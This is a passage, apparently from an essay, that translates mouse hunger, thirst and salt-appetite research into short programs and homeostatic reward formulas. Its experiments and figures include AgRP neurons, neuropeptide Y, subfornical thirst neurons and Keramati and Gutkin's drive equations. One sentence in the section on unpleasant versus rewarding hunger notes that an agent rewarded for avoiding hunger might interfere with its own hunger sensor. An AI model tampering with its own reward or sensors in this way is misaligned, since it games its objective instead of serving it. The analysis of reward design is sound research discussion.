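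So the missing variable is something like how much this food, if the animal can get it, will help it now, which depends on the animal's need as well as on the food. The 2023 ghrelin study removed ghrelin receptors from AgRP neurons to test one way that need and food might combine. It found signs that peanut butter quietened the altered neurons less than normal ones, although the difference in the first minute was only a statistical trend.

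At least part of this variable is learned. Mice that had never encountered chocolate responded to it on the first trial, but the time constant of the response fell from 40 seconds to 17 by the fourth. In later work, a mouse's sensory systems could learn to quieten the neurons in advance after a single experience of a food's calories. In Byrnes's terms, the steering subsystem is using a prediction from the learning subsystem. One line of code can take that prediction as an input, but it doesn't describe how the brain makes it.

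### Calories keep them quiet

The effect of seeing food doesn't last unless calories follow. The same later recordings distinguished a fast, temporary drop in the neurons' activity, caused by sensing food, from a slower, lasting drop caused by nutrients. Nutrients were necessary and sufficient for the lasting drop, and its size was proportional to the calories the mouse received. Injections of hormones that the gut releases after a meal had a similar effect.

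Fat in the gut needs the vagus nerve to quieten AgRP neurons, but sugar does not. Glucose sensors in the intestine and in the vein from the intestine to the liver can act through nerves of the spinal cord instead. Even so, the size of the drop in AgRP activity predicted how much a mouse would eat, regardless of where its body had detected the nutrients. A program that predicts meals can therefore use one variable, `gut_calories`, and leave out the separate routes. Byrnes's estimate depends on simplifications like this one, which experiments support.

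Several recent weight-loss drugs imitate GLP-1, a hormone that the gut releases after meals, and some also imitate a second hormone, GIP. *Incretin receptor agonism rapidly inhibits AgRP neurons to suppress food intake in mice* (2025) reports that activating the receptors for these hormones quickly inhibits AgRP neurons. But when the researchers blocked the GLP-1 receptor, infused nutrients still inhibited the neurons. Blocking the GIP receptor weakened the neurons' response to glucose and to a mixed liquid food, while the weakening of their response to fat narrowly missed statistical significance. So a receptor can be a good drug target even if the body doesn't need it to produce the same effect after an ordinary meal.

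### Hunger that outlasts the firing

AgRP neurons cause eating even though they are quiet during a meal. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016) tested whether the neurons' activity before a meal was enough to cause eating. They used blue light and a light-sensitive protein to activate AgRP neurons in well-fed mice for an hour with no food available, then turned the light off before offering food. The mice ate almost as much as mice that had fasted overnight.

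Mice stimulated for just one minute ate 0.34 grams over the next hour, compared with 0.14 grams without stimulation. The effect grew with longer stimulation and levelled off at about 30 minutes. Making the mice wait another half hour for food reduced their eating only modestly.

Mice also worked for food after an hour of light stimulation had ended. They averaged 223 presses on a lever that delivered pellets and 28 on a dummy lever. Chen and colleagues had suggested in 2015 that the neurons fall quiet when a mouse finds food so that it stops searching. This result counts against a simple version of that idea, since the mice worked hard for food without further stimulation.

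The researchers repeated the test on neurons that drive thirst. Stimulating those neurons made mice drink heavily while the light was on, but an hour of stimulation had no effect on drinking afterward. There were only four mice, but the contrast was sharp. A programmer who used one template for both hunger and thirst would get one of them wrong.

AgRP neurons release three substances that could carry the lasting signal: GABA, which acts quickly at synapses, and two neuropeptides, neuropeptide Y and the AgRP peptide itself. In *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding*, Chen, Essner and colleagues (2019) compared mice that each had one of the three disabled. After 15 minutes of stimulation, mice without working GABA or AgRP signals ate as much as normal mice, but mice without neuropeptide Y ate no more than they would have without stimulation.

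In another test, food was always available and the light went on and off every two minutes. Normal mice ate equally whether it was on or off. Mice without neuropeptide Y ate when the light was on and stopped within seconds of it going off. Restoring neuropeptide Y only in AgRP neurons brought back the normal pattern, so its absence elsewhere in the brain was not responsible.

Chen and colleagues estimated from the mice with normal signalling that this lasting hunger takes about 4 minutes to build up and about 47 minutes to decay. If 47 minutes is the time constant of an exponential decay, roughly half the signal would remain after half an hour, which would be long enough to cover the time between finding food and finishing a meal. The AgRP peptide acts much more slowly. It takes at least two hours to affect eating, and in some experiments its effects have lasted two weeks. The program therefore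 needs at least two variables in place of the single variable `hunger`, and three if it must cover effects that last for days.

Mice that lack neuropeptide Y throughout their lives eat and weigh roughly the same as other mice. Some other mechanism must therefore let them eat enough, even though stimulating their AgRP neurons before food is available does not make them eat more. They did eat more when Chen and colleagues activated these neurons while food was available, using a drug that acts on an engineered receptor. Chen and colleagues could not explain why the drug worked better than light.

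Both methods also make many neurons fire in patterns that no natural fast produces. The experiments show that lasting hunger exists and that neuropeptide Y can sustain it, but not that every meal depends on neuropeptide Y. A program that specifies only that hunger decays slowly fits this evidence better than one that names the molecule, because it remains roughly right for mice that manage without neuropeptide Y.

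### Unpleasant, or rewarding?

The first program multiplies the reward for eating when the animal is hungry. A designer could instead make hunger unpleasant and let the animal learn what stops it. An agent with the first reward function would have a reason to make itself hungry when food was nearby, because eating would then bring more reward. An agent with the second would try to avoid hunger, possibly by interfering with its own hunger sensor.

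Betley, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*, found evidence that hunger is unpleasant. When they activated AgRP neurons in mice while no food was available, the mice came to avoid flavours and places paired with the activation. Silencing the neurons made mice prefer the flavours and places paired with the silencing. On this view, the rapid drop in AgRP activity at the sight of food is useful because it rewards whatever the animal has just done to find the food. *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice* (2023) supports the idea that this drop drives learning. Mice learned about the place where their AgRP neurons switched off, but not when stimulation continued throughout their time there.

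In 2016, Chen and colleagues found the opposite effect. They offered mice calorie-free strawberry and orange gels, then spent four days stimulating the mice's AgRP neurons shortly before giving them the flavour they had liked less. The mice came to prefer that flavour. Other mice could press a lever to activate their own AgRP neurons for five seconds, and they alternated between pressing it and eating. They ate 1.5 grams in a session, compared with 0.39 grams when the lever was disconnected. These mice were making themselves hungry, as the multiplying rule would predict.

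The rule also implies that hunger should not appeal to an animal that has never found food while hungry in this way. The researchers tested this by training another group of mice with no food in the cage, and those mice hardly pressed the lever. Mice trained with food kept pressing even in sessions without it, apparently because they had learned to associate the lever with eating.

Betley and colleagues tested the effect of ongoing hunger-neuron activity without food, whereas Chen and colleagues mostly tested the effects that remained after the activity stopped, or what mice learned when they could eat. Chen's group accepted that hunger could be unpleasant before an animal finds food and still make the food more rewarding afterwards.

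In *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026) found a mechanism for the second half of that account. They activated AgRP neurons while measuring dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation. With no food present, the average dopamine level did not rise, although brief bursts became slightly more common. When chow arrived, the dopamine response was much larger than usual. The response to cocaine was smaller than usual, so activating AgRP neurons did not amplify the response to every reward. Silencing these neurons in hungry mice greatly reduced the dopamine response to food.

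The timing of the dopamine mattered. When the researchers silenced dopamine neurons for the first five minutes after food arrived, mice ate less over the following half hour. Silencing them from minute ten to minute fifteen had no effect. In another test, the researchers silenced the neurons only when a mouse approached food. The mice approached as often as before but ate less.

AgRP neurons have no direct connections to these dopamine neurons, so the researchers stimulated six of their main pathways separately. The pathway to the paraventricular hypothalamus, a nearby region that helps control appetite, had by far the largest effect on dopamine. Neuropeptide Y infused there increased both dopamine and eating, while substitutes for the other two signals did not. But stimulating the pathway to the lateral hypothalamus also made mice eat more, without significantly changing the dopamine response.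 So at least one pathway through which AgRP neurons increase eating doesn't seem to depend on the extra dopamine.

Bacharach and colleagues conclude that hunger is unpleasant in itself and also makes eating more rewarding. Their data support the second claim much more directly than the first, for which the evidence still comes mainly from Betley's group. They don't know why the effect is specific to food. AgRP neurons might influence a special set of dopamine neurons that respond to food, or they might change how general-purpose dopamine neurons handle different inputs. In code, a condition such as `if stimulus_is_food` would cover both possibilities without explaining how the brain checks it.

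If AgRP activity is unpleasant, mice should press a lever to turn it off, but both groups found that they don't. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, each press stopped the stimulation for only 20 seconds. If most of the discomfort comes from the lasting signal, which takes about 47 minutes to decay, such a short break would reduce that signal by less than 1%, and the mouse would have little reason to press again. This explanation is speculative, and it is hard to reconcile with evidence that mice learn from the moment the neurons switch off. For now, a line that subtracts reward in proportion to AgRP activity predicts what mice avoid, but not whether they will press a lever to stop the stimulation.

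### Forty-two ways to fit the same data

A program for AgRP neurons alone leaves out the neighboring POMC neurons, which respond to many of the same signals in the opposite direction and reduce eating. In *Computational Analysis of the Hypothalamic Control of Food Intake*, Tabe-Bordbar and Anastasio (2016) built a model with 12 units, each representing one type of neuron. Eight of these types were in the hypothalamus and four were elsewhere. The model's inputs were leptin, ghrelin, cholecystokinin, serotonin and glucose, and its output was the amount of food eaten.

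Each unit adds up its inputs, weighted by the strength of its receptors, and cannot fall below zero. Leaving out terms for drugs, the POMC unit is

POMC = max(0, *b* + *s*₁ × leptin + *s*₂ × serotonin − *s*₃ × neuropeptide Y − *s*₄ × GABA)

where *b* is the unit's own baseline drive and each *s* is a receptor strength. In the researchers' code, this unit takes seven lines. At that rate, all 12 would take fewer than a hundred, plus a list of 51 numbers for the strengths and baselines.

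Nobody had measured most of those numbers, so Tabe-Bordbar and Anastasio searched for values that reproduced 32 published experiments. In one, stimulating AgRP neurons with light increased eating. In another, removing a serotonin receptor produced no change. The model only had to match the direction of each result. A change of more than 30% from baseline counted as an increase or decrease, and anything smaller counted as no change.

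The search used a genetic algorithm, which starts with a population of random settings, keeps the better ones, and combines and mutates them. Each run had a population of 1,000 and lasted 5,100 generations. Of 1,000 runs, 42 produced settings that matched every experiment. These settings did not fall into obvious clusters, and their average matched the experiments too. But most of the numbers were correlated with others across the 42 settings, so a change in one receptor's strength tended to go with changes in other numbers.

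This is an example of degeneracy, in which different underlying values produce the same behaviour. But much of it may only reflect limited data. By a count of the published table, the 32 experiments supplied 39 results, each with three possible values. That is at most 39 × log₂ 3, or about 62 bits of information, to determine 51 continuous numbers, so it would be surprising if only one setting had worked. The 42 solutions don't show that real mice have 42 kinds of hunger circuit, and better measurements might rule most of them out. The mice that eat normally without neuropeptide Y are stronger evidence of degeneracy in real animals.

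If many settings produce the same behaviour, a short description doesn't need the exact strength of every receptor. Tabe-Bordbar and Anastasio examined four settings in detail, including the two that differed most in overall size, and reached the same main conclusions with each. Those conclusions fit in a few sentences. However, matching all the data is weak evidence that a description is right.

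The model's main result illustrates this. Tabe-Bordbar and Anastasio wanted to explain how mice could eat heavily while AgRP neurons were quiet and POMC neurons active, as in the 2015 recordings. They searched the model for states with that pattern under four settings and found between 6 and 16 in each. In all four, such a state guaranteed heavy eating if neurons releasing neurotensin were active, those releasing orexin were above 20% of their maximum, and those releasing oxytocin were silent. They offered this as a prediction to test in experiments.

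Four months later, Chen and colleagues published the evidence that hunger outlasts the neurons' firing. The model could not represent that explanation, because its units release neuropeptide Y only in proportion to their current activity, so the signal disappears as soon as the neuron stops firing. The model's explanation and Chen's may both be partly true, since neuropeptide Y has to affect other neurons somehow. But the model fitted 32 experiments without a variable that turned out to be essential, because none of them tested whether hunger continues after the firing stops.

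The experiments behind the model also complicate the leptin line. Leptin inhibits AgRP neurons, yet mice bred without leptin receptors on those neurons ate a roughly normal amount. Mice bred without the receptors on any neurons that release GABA overate about as much as mice with no leptin receptors at all. Either leptin acts mainly through other inhibitory cells, or mice that grow up without the receptors on AgRP neurons compensate for the loss. The leptin line could therefore describe the effect on appetite correctly but attribute it to the wrong cells.

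Some of the data may also need revision. *Hypothalamic regulation of sepsis-associated anorexia* (2026) describes a newer finding that mice eat more only when AgRP neurons are active while POMC neurons are inhibited. But in one of the model's 32 experiments, animals ate more when researchers stimulated both groups together. If the newer finding holds under the same conditions, a correct model should fail that test, and some of the 42 settings would no longer count as successes.

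### A revised program

A second program can include most of what researchers have learned since 2015:

```
need   = baseline + a*ghrelin - b*leptin - c*gut_calories
relief = expected_relief(sight, smell, taste, need)
agrp   = max(0, need - relief)

if agrp > lasting_hunger:
    lasting_hunger rises toward agrp over about 4 minutes
else:
    lasting_hunger decays toward agrp over about 47 minutes

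if lasting_hunger > fullness:
    if food_in_reach: eat()
    else: look_for_food()

if stimulus_is_food:
    reward = reward * (1 + d*lasting_hunger)
reward          = reward - e*agrp
pain_signal     = pain_signal * (1 - f*agrp)
heat_production = heat_production * (1 - g*agrp)
```

The revised program has 15 lines, four more than the first. It predicts that the neurons will quieten when food appears, that the mouse will eat anyway, that the neurons will become active again if someone removes the food, and that a fed mouse will eat if the neurons were stimulated earlier. It also predicts that mice will avoid a place where they were hungry without food and prefer a flavour they ate while hungry. The first program gets most of these wrong, but it would still be good enough for someone who only wanted to know whether a mouse will eat more today than yesterday.

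Other findings each need at least one more line:

| Finding | What the program would need |
|---|---|
| The neurons recover much more slowly when food disappears than they quieten when it appears | A second time constant for `relief` |
| The AgRP peptide can increase eating for days | A slower hunger variable |
| A high-fat diet weakens the neurons' response to food and to cholecystokinin | Weights that depend on past diet |
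| Severe infection suppresses appetite | An input for illness |
| One AgRP pathway increases eating only after a substance has suppressed appetite | A rule that reduces `fullness` |
| Noradrenaline and AgRP activity seem to strengthen each other | A positive feedback term |

The diet finding is the hardest of these to fit into a compact description. In *Obesity causes selective and long-lasting desensitization of AgRP neurons to dietary fat*, mice spent six weeks on food that supplied 60% of its calories as fat, then four weeks on ordinary chow. The neurons' response to the sight of food recovered, but their response to cholecystokinin did not. The program treats the weight of each signal as a constant, but these weights depend on what the animal has eaten, and they recover at different rates.

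The pathway in the fifth row runs to the parabrachial nucleus, a brainstem region that handles taste and signals from the gut. *Feeding signals inhibit fluid‐satiation signals in the mouse lateral parabrachial nucleus* (2023) cites experiments in which stimulating this pathway did not increase eating under normal conditions, but did after injections of appetite suppressants such as amylin. *Arcuate AgRP neurons and the regulation of energy balance* (2012) describes mice that stopped eating after researchers destroyed their AgRP neurons, but kept eating if the researchers replaced the lost GABA in the parabrachial nucleus. So AgRP neurons work partly by suppressing a signal that would otherwise stop the animal from eating. The evidence for the last row is thinner. *Adrenergic modulation of melanocortin pathway by hunger signals* (2023) found that activating AgRP neurons slightly raised noradrenaline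 in the paraventricular hypothalamus, and that noradrenaline in turn increased the release of GABA from AgRP neurons.

These additions would bring the program to a little over 20 lines, within Byrnes's estimate of ten to 30 per group. So far, new findings have mostly added a variable or a term. The discovery that the neurons fall quiet before a meal looked like a contradiction in 2015, but accommodating it took only a few lines. However, the count includes only the call to `expected_relief`, not the code inside that function. In a mouse, the function includes recognising food, remembering what it did for the body last time, and judging whether it is within reach. An engineer could train a network to make a similar prediction for an artificial agent without knowing how a mouse does it, but a neuroscientist would need to understand how the function works to explain why one person finds it harder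 than another to walk past a bakery.

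## Thirst, salt appetite and reward as a formula

The program for AgRP neurons takes about 20 lines to describe a single drive, but two equations can cover hunger, thirst, salt appetite and temperature. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) defines drive as the distance between the body's state and its set points, and reward as the amount by which an event shortens that distance. The psychologist Clark Hull proposed in 1943 that rewards work by reducing needs. His theory dominated research on motivation for two decades, until critics found too many exceptions. Keramati and Gutkin's version accounts for some of those exceptions by giving exact numbers and passing them to a learning algorithm.

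### The two equations

Write *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on for the current levels of the quantities the body regulates, and *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on for their set points. If *H* stands for the whole list of current levels, the drive is

*D*(*H*) = ( |*s*₁ − *h*₁|ⁿ + |*s*₂ − *h*₂|ⁿ + … )^(1/*m*)

An event that changes the levels by *K* then brings the reward

*r* = *D*(*H*) − *D*(*H* + *K*)

The exponents *n* and *m* are numbers that the modeller chooses. If both are 2, drive is ordinary straight-line distance, as Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) note in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*. (The 2014 paper gives 1 for this case, apparently a slip.) An animal that is 4 units short of food and 3 short of water then has a drive of √(4² + 3²) = 5. This table shows what a meal worth 4 units of food would do for it, and for two other animals:

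| Food deficit | Water deficit | Drive before the meal | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 3.2 | 4.2 | −1.1 |

The same meal has half the value when the animal is thirsty. In the last row, the animal needs only 1 unit, so the meal overshoots the set point by 3 and acts as a punishment.

Rats work harder for food when they are hungrier, but straight-line distance doesn't capture this. If food is the only need, a mouthful that reduces the deficit by 1 always brings a reward of 1, whether the animal is starving or slightly hungry. Keramati and Gutkin therefore set *n* > *m* > 1. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, for example, the drive from a single need is the square of the deficit. The same mouthful then brings a reward of 16 − 9 = 7 at a deficit of 4, but only 4 − 1 = 3 at a deficit of 2.

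The same choice of exponents makes the agent cautious without any rule about risk. At a deficit of 4, a certain meal of 2 units brings a reward of 12, while a gamble between 4 units and nothing, at even odds, brings 8 on average. With two exponents, the formula reproduces four known patterns: animals value larger portions more, value food more when hungry, value it less when they have another pressing need, and tend to avoid risk.

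### What the proof establishes

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that seeks this reward will also keep its body as stable as it can, provided it discounts the future. Discounting means multiplying a reward by a factor *γ*, somewhat below 1, for every step the agent has to wait. If the drive starts at *D*₀, passes through *D*₁, *D*₂ and so on, and ends at zero, the terms of the total reward mostly cancel and leave

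total reward = *D*₀ − (1 − *γ*) × (*D*₁ + *γD*₂ + *γ*²*D*₃ + …)

The agent cannot change *D*₀, so it can raise its total only by shrinking the bracket, which is the discounted sum of its future deviations. Take an agent with a drive of 5 and *γ* = 0.9. If its drive falls to 3 and then to 0, it collects 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7. If its drive first rises to 8 and then falls to 0, it collects −3 + 0.9 × 8 = 4.2. Without discounting, both routes would total 5, because only the starting and final drives would matter, and the agent would have no reason to avoid a dangerous detour. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals prefer earlier rewards.

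The proof correctly shows that seeking reward and keeping the body stable coincide if reward is the fall in drive, but it doesn't show that animals compute reward that way. It never uses the exponents, so it works for any measure of drive that reaches zero at the set point. The formula also implies that an agent gains nothing by making itself hungry before a meal, because the reward lost as drive rises equals the extra reward from the meal. This seems wrong in at least one case, since mice pressed a lever to activate their own AgRP neurons when they could eat, although artificial stimulation may not be a fair test.

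The formula does better with an old objection to Hull, that animals often act before they have any need. In a 1980 experiment, rats received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same cue. Over eight days, their temperature fell less and less. On the ninth day they got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin simulated 500 agents that could either warm up after the cue or do nothing. The agents learned to warm up because a small temperature deviation before the alcohol prevented a larger one after it.

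An animal can't safely learn from experience that a body temperature above 45°C is bad, because the experience could kill it. In another simulation, Keramati and Gutkin started an agent 30 units from its set point with no knowledge of which actions were harmful. In a million trials it never strayed more than 40 units away, because it usually turned back by chance before going far and then remembered the punishment. Among 100,000 such agents, the farthest reached 61 units. But each action moved the agent only one unit, so it could learn from small deviations before it reached a large one. An animal that falls through ice can't learn this way, and probably needs an innate fear or reflex that the formula doesn't supply.

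### Thirst ends before the water arrives

Applying the formula to thirst requires deciding what the water variable measures, and the obvious candidate is the state of the blood. The subfornical organ, a small structure near the hypothalamus, lies outside the barrier that separates most of the brain from the bloodstream, so its neurons can sample the blood directly. Some of these are the thirst neurons that made mice drink heavily when Chen and colleagues stimulated them. According to *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, such stimulation is also unpleasant, as one would expect if an animal is trying to reduce its drive.

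Zimmerman, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking*, recorded these neurons in awake, freely moving mice. Injections of salt and of mannitol, a sugar alcohol, at the same concentration both made the neurons more active, so the neurons were responding to how concentrated the blood was rather than to sodium in particular. Concentrated blood draws water out of cells, and Wang, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *The organum vasculosum of the lamina terminalis and subfornical organ*, describe channels in the region's neurons and supporting cells that detect such changes. Drugs that lowered blood volume or pressure also activated the neurons, but more slowly and only through the hormone angiotensin. The neurons therefore combine three measurements into something like a single water deficit, which is what the formula needs.

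The match breaks down when the mouse drinks. After a night without water, the neurons' activity began to fall at the first lick and dropped sharply within a minute, levelling off whenever the mouse paused. The mouse stopped drinking when the activity returned to normal. But blood samples taken five minutes after the water appeared were still as concentrated as before, because swallowed water takes tens of minutes to change the blood. An agent that used the formula with blood concentration as its variable would keep drinking throughout that delay and take in far too much water.

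In further tests, the neurons did not respond to the sight of water or to licking an empty bottle, whereas the sight of food quietens AgRP neurons. Very salty water quietened the neurons at first, just as fresh water did, but after about a minute their activity climbed again. They therefore seem to receive an early signal from the mouth that liquid is coming in, and a later one from farther down that depends on the kind of liquid. Later work found that the gut senses how concentrated its contents are and signals this to the brain, partly through the vagus nerve.

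Signals from the mouth can misrepresent how much water an animal has drunk. Cold water reduced the neurons' activity more per lick than warm water did, and cold, dry metal in the mouth reduced it without any water. This may be why sucking ice chips relieves thirst so quickly. By contrast, when hungry mice ate without access to water, the neurons became more active from the start of the meal, before the blood grew more concentrated. Silencing the neurons greatly reduced how much the mice drank with their meals but not how much they ate.

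Keramati and Gutkin's equations can survive all this if the water variable becomes a forecast:

```
water = blood_water
water = water + swallowed_but_not_yet_absorbed
water = water - expected_cost_of_food_just_eaten
```

Their theory already made reward depend on a forecast, in which the animal uses taste and texture to predict how much good a mouthful will do. This explains why food injected into a vein is not rewarding and why calorie-free saccharin is. But they thought that satiety depended only on the water itself. Their evidence was a 1969 experiment in which thirsty animals pecked a key for water. Water delivered straight into the stomach did not teach the animals to peck, but they stopped after the same total amount by either route. The recordings in mice show that sensations in the mouth also reduce thirst, at least for a minute or so. Both results could be right, since signals from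 the gut would correct the estimate based on those sensations well before a long session ended.

Water also interacts with salt in a way that two separate variables don't express. If an animal is short of sodium, drinking plain water would dilute its blood further. *Distinct CCK-positive SFO neurons are involved in persistent or transient suppression* (Matsuda, Hiyama and colleagues, 2020) describes inhibitory cells in the subfornical organ that suppress the thirst neurons when sodium is low. The formula also makes water less rewarding to an animal that lacks salt, but only because it treats every pair of needs this way. It would make water less rewarding to a hungry animal too, whereas the brain has a dedicated circuit for salt and water. A programmer could add such special cases one at a time, but the description would start to look like Byrnes's business logic again.

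### A cue for something disgusting becomes attractive

Salt is the hardest test of the formula because it can be either a punishment or a reward. Laboratory rats get plenty of sodium in their food and may never run short of it, so experimenters can create a need the rats have never had and see whether they already know what to do.

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained twelve rats with metal levers that slid out of the wall. One lever came with a sound and was followed by a squirt of salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. Another lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

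After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge gave the rats two drugs that mimic severe sodium deficiency. The next day they presented the levers without any salt or sugar, so the rats could not discover that salt now tasted good. On the first presentation, the rats went to the salt lever and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. Most also made the licking movements that rats make to pleasant tastes. Their response to the sugar lever did not change measurably, and they still ignored the control lever. Several days later, when their sodium had recovered, the salt lever attracted them much less, although they had not tasted the strong solution again.

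The formula explains this if the rat has stored what the lever predicts, rather than how good or bad the outcome was. Suppose the squirt supplies 4 units of sodium and no other need matters. A rat at its set point overshoots by 4, for a reward of −4. A rat with a deficit of 5 reduces it to 1, for a reward of +4. The rat can make this calculation the first time it is short of salt, using its present state and its memory of the taste.

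A simpler learning algorithm, used in many reinforcement learning programs, stores only a value for each situation, built up from past rewards. It would fail here because all of the rat's experiences with the lever had been bad, and none had come while it was short of salt. Keramati and Gutkin describe both kinds of algorithm and use the same reward equation for both. So a designer can learn from the salt experiment that the agent must predict the contents of an outcome and work out their value afresh, a requirement the equation leaves out.

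Even rats don't always do this. Robinson and Berridge cite earlier experiments in which salt-deprived rats failed to repeat actions that had produced salt until they had tasted salt again in their new state. They think the distinctive cue made the difference. In a discussion below Byrnes's essay on these rats, a reader, Jennifer, suggested that hunger signals push ideas of food into memory until a plan forms. Byrnes thought the brainstem waits until the cortex happens to think of eating, and then rewards the thought. His version fits the importance of the cue, since the lever would bring salt to mind and a rat without a lever might never think of it. One rat did go to the lever's place before the lever appeared, but the place was part of what it had learned.

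Robinson and Berridge prefer a rival equation from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009). For salt, it adds the logarithm of a factor *κ* to the value the animal has learned. Normally *κ* is 1, so its logarithm is 0 and the learned value is unchanged. If the learned value is −2 and depletion raises *κ* to 20, the value becomes about −2 + 3 = +1. This describes the reversal, but a single *κ* applied to every cue would also have made the control lever attractive. The equation therefore requires a separate *κ* for each need and a record of which cues serve which need. Keramati and Gutkin's version includes that record, because *K* lists the sodium, water and energy in each outcome. Keramati and Gutkin also object that a factor based on the animal's present state cannot explain why rats warm up before the alcohol has had any effect. *Modeling the effects of motivation on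 choice and learning* (2020) extends their theory to describe how the brain might adjust learned values to the body's state.

Keramati and Gutkin's formula fits the sugar lever results less well. Its exponents imply that a severe sodium deficit should make sugar less attractive, yet the rats approached the sugar lever about as often as before. With twelve rats, the experiment could have missed a modest decline. The formula also does not easily explain why rats that were not short of food liked sugar so much in the first place, unless they overestimated its benefit.

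Dopamine recordings support this general account. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019), the taste of salt reduced the activity of rats' dopamine neurons in normal conditions, but after sodium depletion it produced larger peaks than sugar did. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) finds that Keramati and Gutkin's equations fit dopamine signals of this kind.

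The rats' knowledge of salt must be partly innate. According to *Parallels and Overlap* (2018), animals that have never tasted a strong salt solution drink it eagerly as soon as they are short of sodium. So the genome must connect the taste of salt to the need for sodium, and the equations assume that connection.

### Do drives have set points?

Slime Mold Time Mold's *The Mind in the Wheel* (2025), a series of blog essays, builds a whole psychology from set points. It divides motivation among "governors" that work like thermostats. Each measures a quantity, compares it with a target and produces an error signal, which we feel as an emotion. Thirst would be the error signal of a governor that keeps blood concentration at 280 to 295 milliosmoles per kilogram, or some biological stand-in for that range. The governors then vote on what the animal does.

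The series borrows a good test from the engineer William Powers for finding out what a system controls. An experimenter disturbs a quantity and sees whether the system's behaviour opposes the disturbance. If it doesn't, the system isn't controlling that quantity. Zimmerman and colleagues' recordings amount to such a test. Blood concentration stays high for minutes after a mouse stops drinking, and the mouse does nothing to lower it. A thirst governor would therefore have to control a forecast of blood concentration, which is a possible reading of the "stand-in".

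In his reply, *Re SMTM*, Byrnes agrees that feedback is real and that finding the innate drives should be a priority, but he thinks the thermostat picture is too specific. In the circuit around AgRP neurons, he finds no single component that holds the target or subtracts the current level from it. He also doubts that every pleasure corrects an error. Describing a beautiful view as correcting a shortage of beautiful views explains nothing.

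Byrnes describes a drive, using the need to urinate as an example, as a circuit in the steering subsystem that receives a signal from the body and has four kinds of output. It adjusts reflexes such as the tension of the bladder wall, produces a conscious feeling, makes that feeling unpleasant and its relief pleasant, and forces attention onto it. Byrnes thinks drives influence voluntary behaviour by contributing to reward, not by directly influencing the choice of action. He points out that people sometimes avoid drinking now so that they won't need a toilet later. At that moment the bladder's governor has no error to correct, so it would have no direct influence on the choice, but a learning system can predict the discomfort and plan around it. Keramati and Gutkin agree that drives act through reward, but they and Byrnes differ over whether one distance can stand for the whole set of circuits.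 The thirst results favour Byrnes, since each variable needed its own inputs and exceptions.

Peter Sterling, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, instead criticises thermostats for responding only after something goes wrong. In *Predictive regulation and human design*, Sterling (2018) argues that evolution favours animals that use energy efficiently, and that predicting and preventing errors is more efficient than correcting them. He calls this predictive regulation allostasis. For example, the liver's internal clock prepares it before meals, and muscles prepare before exercise.

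Two responses that regulate fluid balance also don't need a deficit to start them. *Predicting changes in osmolality* (Yang, Wang and Oka, 2021) describes two circuits that adjust vasopressin, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain water, during eating and drinking and before the blood changes. *Circadian Rhythms of the Hypothalamus* (2021) describes neurons in the brain's daily clock that connect to a thirst centre and cause anticipatory thirst.

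Keramati and Gutkin reply that their agents also predict, even with fixed set points, because they learn which actions will prevent deviations. Yoshida and colleagues add that such an agent may allow a larger error for a while. During an infection, for instance, a fever moves temperature away from its usual level but helps bring immune signals back to normal, so a deviation like this does not necessarily mean that a set point has changed.

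The two theories disagree about one experiment. Keramati and Gutkin say that the allostatic account treats anticipatory responses as reflexes, such as shivering, whereas their own theory implies that an animal could also learn to press a lever for warmth when it hears a signal that cold is coming. That seems likely, since animals readily learn to press levers to avoid other unpleasant events. But many innate predictions, such as the clock's, probably involve no learning within the animal's lifetime, so a description of thirst has to include them separately even if the reward equation is right.

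A more radical proposal is that some set points don't exist. The level of a lake stays fairly steady because more water flows out when the lake is high, and nothing in the lake represents a target. On the "settling point" view, body weight may be steady for a similar reason. Keramati and Gutkin answer that one can write an energy function for such a system, with its lowest point at the settling level, and treat that function as the drive. This works as long as conditions stay the same. But if it rains more, the lake settles at a new level and someone has to rewrite the function, whereas a model of the inflow and outflow would have predicted the change.

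Their treatment of overeating shows how hard it can be to tell these accounts apart. To represent very tasty food, they add a bonus *T* to the reward. When drive is the squared distance from a single set point, the bonus has exactly the same effect on behaviour as raising that set point by *T*/(2*K*), where *K* is the food's nutritional content, or making the animal underestimate its reserves by the same amount. Watching the animal eat is therefore not enough to determine which of the three is true.

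Body fat is a further problem for the formula, which penalizes a surplus as much as an equal shortage. The philosopher Mohan Matthen, in *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire* (2023), notes that the body corrects a surplus of fat less effectively than a shortage, and that the set point tends to drift upward. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that a more general theory would need adjustable set points and a more flexible drive function. Both changes would be easy to program, but each would add numbers that someone has to measure.

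### Predictions and limits

Keramati and Gutkin listed several predictions that could distinguish their theory from its competitors. Suppose a rat has been pressing a lever for 1 gram of food per press, and the amount suddenly drops to an eighth of a gram. A simple thermostat would switch directly to a faster steady rate of pressing. Their agent waits its usual interval, learns that one press is no longer enough, presses in a burst until it reaches the set point, then settles down. They also predict that an animal offered two events with opposite effects on its body will take the helpful one first.

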